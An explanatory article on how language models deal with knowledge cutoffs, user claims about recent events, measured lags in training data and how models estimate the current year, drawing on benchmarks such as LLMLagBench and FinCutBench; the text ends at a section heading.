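# How language models handle recent events, outdated training data and what users tell them about the present

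## What a language model knows about the present

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A developer trains a model on text collected up to a certain date, then keeps it in service for months or years after release. During that time ministers resign and software changes, and users mention these changes as ordinary facts, but the model's training data doesn't include them. The model may contradict the user, avoid the subject, go along with what the user says or look the matter up. Its response depends partly on its training and partly on the text it receives with the question.

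The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before. In the youngest age group, the figure is 17%. Of the people who use chatbots this way, 35% want the latest news and 33% ask whether a source is reliable, and outdated training data can make both kinds of answer wrong. The same problem affects everyday work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant that finished training in January and has no information about code libraries released in March.

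### Training, and why it stops

The first stage of training is pre-training. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights so that it gets a little better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for users of its Gemini models, gives the example "The dog jumped over the", after which a model might give "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

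Facts get into a model's weights as a by-product of learning to predict text. To predict well, the model must favour "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is" and, after "the transport minister", the name of whoever held that post in the articles it processed. The model contains no list of dated facts that an engineer could open and correct.

Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, says on its Transparency Hub that it aimed to make Claude Sonnet 5.5 an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and further training makes the preferred kinds more likely. The model may also learn some new facts at this stage, but post-training mainly affects its conduct, including how readily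 it contradicts a user or admits ignorance. For example, post-training considerably influences the tone a chatbot uses to correct someone who names the wrong minister, although the model learns the right name mostly in pre-training.

After training, a model's weights stop changing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. A chatbot's "memory" of earlier chats is a separate database of notes, which the model can consult much as it would an attached file.

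The main technical obstacle to adding news to a model as it arrives is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model learned before. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They trained twenty invented facts into its weights one after another (for example, that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C), then asked about the first nineteen. When the training for each fact consisted of the same statement in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. When the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the fact in the prompt next to the question, the model scored 91%, compared with 4% without the fact. The last two scores were marked more leniently,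 so the gap between 46% and 91% is partly an artefact, but it is still much easier to give a model a fact in the prompt than to train it into the weights.

An experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and twenty made-up facts doesn't show what a large laboratory could do with a large model. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old text in with the new, but that takes time and computing power, and nobody does it daily. Researchers are also working on models that change after release. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) comments on a model by Jiajun Fan and colleagues that adjusts its own weights. They tested it by giving it a "broken" version of itself to repair. Downes still describes training a model and then freezing it as the normal arrangement.

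A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives as the end of the period the model knows about reliably. Anthropic's specifications page, *Claude Fable 5*, lists a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June 2026, so the model's knowledge was already more than four months out of date at release. Anthropic promises to keep the model available until at least 9 June 2027, when the gap will be more than sixteen months.

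Cutoffs differ a lot between models, even within one company. One version of Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists dates from August 2023, for Claude Opus 3, to January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, so a user who switches models can lose more than two years of news without noticing. Some developers give no date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports a cutoff of September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and no public one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. The date a developer states can also differ from the effective cutoff, which is the point where tests show that the model's knowledge of a subject runs out.

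### No clock

A language model has no clock of its own. The computer it runs on has one, but the model receives only text, so it doesn't receive the date unless someone writes it into that text. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, keep track of the order of tokens, but *ChronoState* (2026) points out that order is not elapsed time. The fortieth token follows the thirty-ninth whether a second or a week lies between them.

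Between messages the model is not running, a state that *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) calls "temporal isolation". If neither message carries a date, the model cannot tell whether a user replied at once or a fortnight later. It can register how long a message is but not how long the user took to write it. The paper allows that a model might in theory estimate how much time passes while it writes from the number of tokens it has produced, but at best this would give it the elapsed time, not the date. In an article from The Verge that Slashdot summarised, Yervant Kulbashian, an AI robotics expert, compared the model's position to that of a castaway on an island with plenty of books and no watch.

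A language model can guess the current year from the most recent material in its training data, but the guess can be poor. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) cites a case in which a user asked Nano Banana, Google's image model, for the key events of December 2024. The model replied that the date was in the future, although its documented training cutoff was June 2025. Apparently, a model can treat a month as future even when that month falls within its training period.

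### Four ways for the present to get in

A deployed model can therefore find out about the present only from the input in its context window, the text it can process at one time. This information usually gets there in one of four ways.

One way a model can learn the date is from its system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It often contains the date and rules of behaviour. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) publishes one such prompt. The version of 9 November 2026 has a slot for the current date and time, which software fills in. It also gives the end of May 2026 as the model's cutoff and instructs the model to answer as a highly informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the current date. In a template that Tabbit reproduces, Google suggests shorter wording for its Gemini 3 Flash model,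 "Remember it is 2026 this year", followed by a line giving January 2025 as the cutoff.

The developer can also write news into the prompt. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored them on 1 July. Because this happened after Opus 5's cutoff, Anthropic included a short notice of the events in that model's prompt. It added that the model knows of them "only from this notice", and instructed the model to confirm them and not to deny that the suspension happened. Anthropic probably wrote that last instruction because it had seen such denials or expected them. But the notice covers only one story, which is of special interest to Anthropic, and no developer can keep the rest of the world's news in a prompt.

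Web search can give a language model information newer than its training data. The model or the software around it sends a query to a search engine, and the system copies text from the results into the context window, where the model can use it in its answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a later conversation that doesn't include those results starts again from what the model learned in training. A chatbot with search switched on doesn't use it every time. An automatic decision, called search routing, determines whether it answers from memory or searches first.

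The remaining source of information about the present is what the user says. If a user says that a minister has resigned, that may be the only mention of the event in the context window. The statement comes without a source, and it could be a mistake, a joke or the opening of a short story. A user's statement about something said to have happened after the model's knowledge cutoff is called a post-cutoff claim.

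### A minister resigns

In an invented example, a model's cutoff is the end of May 2026. On 20 November, a user writes that the transport minister, Maria Voss, resigned last week and asks who will now decide on the new rail line. Voss did resign on 13 November.

The model's training text included many articles in which Voss is the transport minister, so the model readily produces her name after the title. Its weights contain nothing about a resignation, but they would be identical whether she never resigned or resigned after the training text ended. This ambiguity causes most of the difficulty. The lack of any record of a resignation is decent evidence that she didn't resign in March 2026, because the press would have covered it and the training text would probably have included the coverage. It is no evidence about whether she resigned in November, after the training text ended.

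The context window contains the system prompt and the user's message. If the system prompt gives both the current date and the training cutoff, the model can work out that nearly six months are missing from its training data and that "last week" falls within them. If it has web search, it should look up the resignation and report who has taken over. Otherwise, it can tell the user that its information ends in May and that it cannot confirm the news. It can still explain who normally makes such decisions while the post is vacant, since that depends on rules that were in place long before May.

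If the prompt gives no date, or gives one that the model doesn't use, the model assumes it is still May and tells the user that Voss has not resigned. The model may not run a search, or the search may return an old government page that lists Voss as minister and seems to confirm the error.

Even when a model has the correct date, it can rely on its training data over what the user tells it. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model "may revert to its training data rather than your prompt". The warning is about hypothetical scenarios, such as a prompt which states that crabs are fictional. The same thing probably happens with some real news, because a surprising event can conflict with what the model learned just as an invented one can.

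If Voss had only threatened to resign and the user had misread a headline, the model's weights, the system prompt and the user's message would be exactly the same. If the model responded by discussing likely successors, its whole answer would be based on something that didn't happen.

### Two errors

The two versions of the story fill a small table.

| | Model accepts the claim | Model rejects the claim |
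|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** (Voss resigned) | Correct acceptance | False denial |
| **Claim is false** (Voss only threatened to) | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

A false denial is rejecting a true claim about events after the training cutoff, and a false acceptance is agreeing with a false one. It is easy to build a model that avoids one of these errors entirely. Suppose a hundred users each report a resignation and ninety are right. A model that agrees with everyone makes ten false acceptances and no false denials, while one that trusts only its memory makes ninety false denials and no false acceptances. The first model makes far fewer errors in this made-up example, but counting errors ignores how harmful each one is. Agreeing with a false report of a drug recall could do more harm than doubting several true ones.

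Most models will fall somewhere between these extremes, because claims differ in plausibility. Ministers often resign, so a model can reasonably accept that one has resigned on less evidence than it would need to accept that a country has abolished its parliament. But plausibility is only a rough guide to truth. Training a model to be more sceptical will make it reject more false claims but also more true, surprising ones, and training it to be more trusting will do the reverse. The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues gives some idea of how far trust can go. The model that scored 91% was reasoning from invented sentences in its prompt, most of which conflicted with what is known about the world. The score shows that a model can reason quite fluently from a false premise, but it doesn't measure how often a model accepts false claims, because the researchers didn't ask the model whether the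 sentences were true.

A model can also decline to give a verdict. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify without a search. This avoids both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, but the user doesn't learn whether the claim is true. To reduce both errors and still give an answer, the model needs evidence from outside its memory and the user's message, which usually means a search. The trade-off between these errors also affects how to interpret any test of these systems, because a model that agrees with every claim will get a perfect score on a test that contains only true recent news.

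## Why training data lag behind the calendar

The older a model's knowledge is at the time of a conversation, the more likely the user is to mention something newer. Developers stop collecting training text weeks or months before they release a model, so its knowledge is already out of date at release, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. The training text also tends to contain little about the last months before the cutoff, so the model can be unreliable about events from well before the cutoff date its developer gives.

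### Before and after release

Developers release a model some time after its crawler (the program that copies pages from the web) stops, because they first have to filter the text, remove duplicates, pre-train the model for weeks or months, post-train it and test its safety. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, gives the dates for one model. OpenAI crawled the web from about March 2013 to May 2026, collected some of the training data as late as 6 August, and put the model on the EU market on 3 September. The model's specifications page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, four months before release.

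Anthropic was still collecting data for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). It released the model on 23 July but gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026. The summary doesn't break the training data down by date, but the data include material other than web pages, such as chats from users who allow it. Someone chatting in July may mention a July event, but a few such mentions contain much less information than a month of news coverage.

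The delay after release is usually longer than the delay before it, as the dates for Claude Fable 5 showed. A user who stays with the same model for a year adds a year to the lag, far more than the few weeks a developer can save by training faster.

### The thin last months

People keep writing about an event for years after it happens. If a minister took office in May 2022, the web in 2026 contains the announcement, four years of articles that name the minister and a much-revised encyclopedia entry. For a minister who took office in May 2026, a crawl that ends that month picks up only a few weeks of news. The model therefore gets far fewer chances to learn the second minister's name. In an experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, repetition in varied wording made a large difference to recall.

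A model can have text about an event in its training data and still answer as though the event never happened. Researchers therefore have to test the model to find its effective cutoff, the point where its useful knowledge ends, because the date of the newest document doesn't show it.

### Old copies of the web

Cheng and colleagues made an early attempt in *Dated Data* (2024), using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

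perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Suppose editors change an encyclopedia article from "The minister is Voss" to "The minister is Lind", and count each word as one token. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the first three words, 0.4 to "Voss" and 0.01 to "Lind". The perplexity is about 2.1 for the old version and 5.3 for the new one, so the model's knowledge of this page appears to date from before the change. Researchers can repeat the comparison over dated versions of many pages. The model's effective cutoff for that source is the date of the versions it predicts best.

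The method showed that models' knowledge was often older than the dates of their training data suggested. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this work and gives two causes. One is outdated content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. A new batch can include pages that nobody has updated for years and old copies of pages that have since changed. The other is faulty deduplication. Software that removes repeated text can miss copies that differ by a few words, so ten slightly different old versions of an article may remain beside one current version. The model then predicts the old wording best, even though the new wording was also in its training data.

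OpenAI and Anthropic both list Common Crawl among their sources for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so old copies could still pull current models' knowledge backwards. How much they do so is hard to check from outside, because the perplexity method requires access to a model's probabilities, which in practice limits it to open models. (The associative year, the current year implied by the verb tenses a model predicts, is another way to estimate the cutoff.)

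### Asking about dated events

A test like *LLMLagBench* works on any model that answers questions. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. They rejected "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?" because the answer was known in advance.

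The model under test may reply that it doesn't know. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and ran a changepoint algorithm, which looks for dates at which the average shifts. It divides the series into segments, each with its own average, and keeps an extra division only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty. The researchers don't have to specify the number of changes in advance, so the algorithm can find several partial cutoffs in one model.

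xAI's Grok-4 gave the clearest result. It averaged about 1.7 on events from the start of 2021 to late 2024, then dropped in November 2024, xAI's stated cutoff, and again around the new year. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a more complicated pattern, averaging 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024 and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of later material.

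That explanation is open to doubt. In the results, eleven models from nine developers have their first drop in late February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. Perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or the web text that all the developers draw on changed. The later drops differ from model to model and look more like real cutoffs.

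Pęzik and colleagues warn that DeepSeek-V3, which scores the answers, could give a false denial a high score because it sounds reasonable. For example, a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025) might answer that he is still alive. They judge such errors too rare to change the detected dates much. For one model they checked, only 20 of 252 answers about events after the cutoff received full marks.

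### A plateau, a slope and another plateau

Some models decline to answer questions about recent events even when they have some knowledge of them, which makes the cutoff look earlier than it is. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the model to choose one of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The test has 9,000 questions, 200 for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about Chinese markets and half are in English about American ones. One question asks on which day in August 2024 the S&P 500 share index had its lowest close. The model answers each question three times without a web search.

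Li and colleagues first test whether accuracy falls over time at all. If it does, they fit a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. Between S, the last month of the high plateau, and B, the first month of the low one, the fitted accuracy in month t is

low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S).

They try every permitted pair of months and keep the pair with the smallest squared error. Month B in that pair is their effective cutoff. To see how much this cutoff depends on the choice of questions, they repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples.

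For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline starts in October 2025 and ends in June 2026, and the fitted curve has already lost half its height by February 2026. Thin coverage of the last months would produce this pattern, although Anthropic may also have used less text from those months for other reasons. Follow-up writing that accumulates for years is a better explanation for policy decisions than for share prices, which few people write about again. The dates differ by subject in that direction, as the decline ends in March 2026 for questions about market movements, in June for industries and in August for economic policy. August was the latest month the method could return, so that date is less certain.

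Harder questions in later months don't explain the declines. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to older Qwen2.5 models, which had to guess throughout because they were released before the period the questions covered. Their accuracy fell by 3.9 points between the first four and last four months of GPT-6 Astra's test period, while Astra's fell by 50.2 points. A similar control on *LLMLagBench* would help settle what happened in February 2023.

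The estimated dates are much more precise for some models than for others. For GPT-6 Astra, 97% of the resamples gave June 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February, but it was never far above guessing, and the middle 90% of its estimates run from July 2024 to April 2025. Li and colleagues detected no decline in the small model Qwen3.5-4B, probably because it knew few of these facts from any month.

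They also repeated the questions from January to September 2026 with "I don't know" as an extra option. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose an answer, it was right 53.8% of the time. With the extra option, it declined 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its remaining answers were right. Some of the 53.8% was luck, but the model clearly had more knowledge of 2026 than its answers showed when it could decline. *LLMLagBench* invites models to say that they don't know, so it could put the cutoff too early for a model that declines this often.

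### When the stated date is wrong

A model's useful knowledge can end before the cutoff date its developer declares. Pęzik and colleagues list OpenAI's declared cutoff for its open model GPT-OSS-120B as July 2024, but they found a single drop ten months earlier, in September 2023. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

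The stated date can also be too early. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Li and colleagues measured June. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because B marks the bottom of the slope and a cautious company might reasonably pick a date near the top. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's date and the measured one are both June 2026, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because B marks the month by which the model's accuracy on financial facts had finished falling.

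Later training can also add knowledge from after the stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some developers' dates may cover only pre-training, and that user preference data collected afterwards can contain traces of newer events. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in the system prompt that the cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They admit that this isn't proof, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October and the model might have guessed the day.

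A system prompt can supply newer facts too. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for Anthropic's chatbot mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Without such prompts or web searches, a model with fixed weights cannot know about events after its release date. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff when a model must not know about an event.

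### Anthropic's two cutoffs

Some of the confusion comes from using one date for two things. Anthropic now lists both a training data cutoff, when the training material ends, and a reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which it considers the model's knowledge dependable. Anthropic's specifications page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives June 2026 for both. Li and colleagues report that Haiku 4.5's training data run to July 2025 but its reliable knowledge only to February 2025. Their own test also gave February, with the wide margin of error already described.

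Anthropic hasn't always distinguished between the two dates. In an earlier description of Claude Sonnet 4, it gave March 2025 as the knowledge cutoff and said the model's knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" up to then. Pęzik and colleagues, however, list January 2025 as Anthropic's date for the same model. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's help page for users gives only the July date. A user who relies on that page would expect the model to know about a minister appointed in May 2025, but it may well not know.

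### What a lag costs

A simple calculation turns months of lag into errors. Suppose that an office changes hands every four years on average, and that a change is equally likely at any time. In a short period of h years the chance of a change is about h/4. The chance that the holder is still in place after t years is then e^(−t/4), so the chance that the name in the model's memory is out of date is

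1 − e^(−t/4).

After half a year, the model will be wrong about who holds about 12% of such offices, and after a year and a half, about 31%. If a user asks about twenty of them, the model will get about two wrong in the first case and about six in the second.

Offices don't change hands at a constant rate. An election can replace most of a cabinet in a week, so a model's list of twenty ministers from one country may be nearly all right or mostly wrong, even if the long-run average is the same. The estimate also depends on the date from which t is measured. In January 2026, Haiku 4.5 was six months past its training data cutoff, which gives about two errors in twenty, and eleven months past its reliable knowledge cutoff, which gives about four.

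Users may not notice such errors, because they can occur even when the question isn't about news. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. The model relied on older and less protective American standards and did not indicate that the rules might have changed.

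### Cutoffs in late 2026

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the same cutoff, so a newer version number doesn't always mean newer knowledge. The table lists the developers' dates beside those Li and colleagues measured. A dash in the measured column means they didn't test the model. The lag is the time from the developer's stated month, or from the measured month if the developer gives no date, to December 2026.

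| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Measured on financial questions | Lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | – | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | – | 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | 10 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 in some domains) | March 2026 | 9 months (23 in some domains) |
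| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | None | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | March 2026 | 9 months |

Not all of these are their makers' newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* includes one for Gemini 4 Argon.

Whether the lag has shrunk since January 2026 depends on the measure. The Claude models in use that month were five or six months behind, since their training data ended in August 2025 for Opus 4.5 and July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The current Claude models are six months behind, so by that measure the lag has not shrunk. But measured from the reliable knowledge cutoff, Haiku's lag has fallen from eleven months to six. The gap between that cutoff and release has also halved, from eight months for Haiku 4.5 to four for Haiku 5.5. Paleka and colleagues noticed in 2025 that cutoffs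 were moving closer to release dates.

Google has reduced the lag in some domains but not in others. The Gemini 3 models, with a cutoff of January 2025, were a year behind in January 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash is nine months behind in the domains that Google has updated. In the others, its knowledge still stops at January 2025, so it is 23 months behind, long enough for seven or eight of the twenty officeholders to have been replaced.

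## How a model works out what year it is

A model could allow for this lag by using the date in its system prompt, but training has already given it more than one sense of what year it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University, measures two of them: the associative year, which a model's verb tenses imply, and the declarative year, which the model states when asked. A line in the system prompt can change the declarative year while barely affecting the associative year.

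### "In 1960 there was"

To find the associative year, the researchers give a model an unfinished sentence such as "In 1960 there" and read off the probabilities for the next word. A high probability for "was" implies that 1960 is in the past. They repeat this for every year in a range. Let P(past) be the combined probability of "was" and "were" after a given year, and P(future) the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will". The associative year is then the first year in the range for which

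P(past) < P(future).

The test groups the present tense with the future because English often uses the present for future events too, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". On average, the five verbs account for more than 90% of the probability, so the test leaves out little of what the model might write.

In an invented example, a model continues "In 2023 there" with "was" at a probability of 0.45, "were" at 0.20, "is" at 0.10, "are" at 0.05 and "will" at 0.12. The past tense totals 0.65, against 0.27 for the present and future. After "In 2024 there", the model gives "was" 0.25, "were" 0.10, "is" 0.15, "are" 0.10 and "will" 0.32, so the past tense totals only 0.35, against 0.57. If the past tense also led in every earlier year, the model's associative year is 2024.

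The researchers measure the declarative year with ten prompts, including "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." They take the model's most likely year for each prompt, average the ten years and round the result. For example, eight answers of 2023 and two of 2021 average 2022.6, which rounds to 2023. The spread of the answers also matters, because five answers of 2010 and five of 2020 would average 2015, even though none of the answers was 2015.

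### Tense follows the pre-training text

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the associative year of 13 base models, which have only been pre-trained, and compared it with when each model's training data ended. The average error was 0.85 years. The perplexity method, which finds the dated version of an encyclopedia article that a model predicts best, had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models.

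Nearly all of that difference comes from the newer models. For the five models whose data ended in September 2020, the perplexity method was off by six months each time, about as good as the tense test. For the eight whose data ended in 2023, its dates were four years too early on average, while the tense test was off by a little over a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to the perplexity method, because an early date is correct when a model's knowledge of a source comes from old web copies. The associative year is a good estimate of when the training text stops, but it doesn't show how much the model knows about that year.

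Eight of the 13 estimates were too early and only one was too late, as expected if training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. A finer version of the test, with prompts such as "In May 2023 there", reduced the average error to nine months. But it estimated January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, five years after that model's data ended, so an estimate for a single model needs some caution.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo2 models, so the researchers could check whether the models' tenses follow the training text. The models are pre-trained first on a large general web crawl, then on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Between the two stages, the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers also counted which verbs followed the exact words "In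 [year] there" in samples of the text. Those counts alone implied 2020 for the web crawl and 2024 for the later collection. Post-training hardly changed the associative year.

Models' factual answers turned out to be a much worse guide to the year than their use of tense. The researchers asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Winter Olympics. The answer "PyeongChang" implies a year between 2018 and 2021. The base OLMo2 models gave the answer that was correct at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and one that used to be correct for 81%. In a related test, the models preferred the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", although those games took place in 2026. Facts are probably a worse guide than tense because the training text contains a great many sentences that combine a year with a tense,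 but fairly few that state any one fact about an Olympic host. A model can therefore use tenses that fit 2023 and still name the officeholders of 2019.

### The stated year settles in post-training

Base models have no firm answer when asked what year it is. After both stages of pre-training, the small OLMo2 model's ten answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave the year it wrote a probability of only about 6%. After the next step, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the model answered every prompt with 2023, with an average probability of 60%. That was also the most frequent year in the example conversations.

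Fine-tuning might have had this effect simply by teaching the model to answer questions, or the model might have picked up the answer from years in the examples. To find out which, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on altered data. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model consistently answered 2021, but with a probability of only 19%. A control model fine-tuned on the full data answered 2023 with a probability of 47.5%.

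In eight other versions, they shifted every number between 1000 and 9999 up or down by a constant. The models' answers shifted with the data and were never more than a year off. The model trained on examples shifted by 200 years answered 2223. Training a model to follow instructions therefore seems to make its answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives. A developer who reused old conversations to post-train a new model could probably end up with one that gives an old year, unless the prompt corrected it.

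### What happens inside the model

As a model processes a sentence, each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activation. The researchers looked for a single direction in the space of these lists that carries the information about tense. If h₁ is the activation for the year in "In 1960, there", h₂ is the activation at the same place in "In 2050, there", and u is a direction of length one, they replace h₁ with

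h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁) · u) u.

This changes h₁ only along that direction. If u represents tense, the model should now continue the sentence about 1960 with "will" or another present or future verb. In OLMo2-7B, which has 32 layers, the researchers found directions that worked this way at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22.

A randomly chosen direction succeeded 14% of the time, which is the share of test pairs in which the tense didn't need to change. A network with random weights scored zero. Swapping in ordinary words, as in "In Amsterdam there", mostly failed. But numbers from sums such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is" worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers and much less often in later ones. The early layers apparently treat any four-digit number that looks like a year as a year, and context starts to matter in later layers. The process resembles recalling that Peru's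 capital is Lima, with the year in place of "Peru" and the tense in place of "Lima".

The researchers found no such clear pattern for the stated year. They switched off parts of OLMo2-7B, five layers at a time, while it processed four kinds of prompt, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The parts that mattered changed with the prompt's wording and format. The first token was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time. In the tense test, the same method identified the year token as important, which agrees with the result from the swapped directions. Testing four phrasings in one model can't rule out a common pathway that this method misses, but the evidence suggests that a model works out the two years in different ways.

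### Attempts to change the year

If the two years have separate mechanisms, changing one may not change the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on versions of the small OLMo2 model: adding a line to the system prompt, fine-tuning on shifted years and editing the weights directly.

In one experiment, the system prompt contained the sentence "The current year is" followed by a target year, which ranged over all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A model with ordinary fine-tuning stated the right year 50.7% of the time. A version that had such a sentence in its system prompt throughout fine-tuning did so 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched the target for only about six of the 351 years (1.7%).

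That last figure slightly understates how well prompting works in ordinary use. A deployed model is usually a year or two past its cutoff, so it doesn't need to write as if it were 1900 or 2223. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so only targets in that range could match. The paper gives individual results for eight target years, and the only one within a decade after the model's 2023 cutoff, 2029, did match. But when the prompt set the year to 2041, the tenses implied 2024, so the model doesn't simply move as far towards the target as it can.

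Larger and newer models still had the problem. The researchers repeated the prompting test on two families of open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and counted only exact matches.

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Verb tenses match the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
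| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size doesn't explain much here. The largest Qwen model has the best tense score, but the 2B model easily beats the 4B and 9B models, and the largest Gemma model states the prompted year far less often than the 12B one. A score of 53.3% over such a wide range of years shows that a prompt can sometimes change a model's tenses substantially. The 4B and 9B Qwen models always stated the prompted year, but their tenses almost never matched it.

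Fine-tuning on shifted years had mixed results. The associative year matched the target exactly for 2029, but was 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058. When the researchers shifted the data into the past, or 200 years ahead, it stayed at 2020 or 2022. Even the near misses are less impressive than they look, because the associative year is only the first year in which the past tense is less likely than the future tense. Over the whole range of years, the tenses of the 2041 and 2058 models fitted their targets worse than if the models had always given past and future equal probability. Shifting all the dates would also be a bad way to update a real product, since it teaches the model false dates for everything else.

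Weight editing directly changes a small set of a model's weights so that certain prompts produce a chosen result. An edit aimed at the stated year matched all eight target years, but the year implied by the model's verb tenses stayed between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the tenses brought the implied year within six years of every target, with the best overall fit of any method, but the stated year remained 2022 or 2023. The researchers do not report combining both edits in one model.

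An earlier attempt, *Set the Clock* (2024), fine-tuned Meta's LLaMa2 to answer factual questions as of 2021 or 2022. This worked better than stating the year in the prompt. The questions put to the fine-tuned model included no date, so the training had probably made it favour the more recent of the facts it already had. The model did better for 2021 than for 2022, perhaps because its training text contained less about 2022.

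### Large models that have the date

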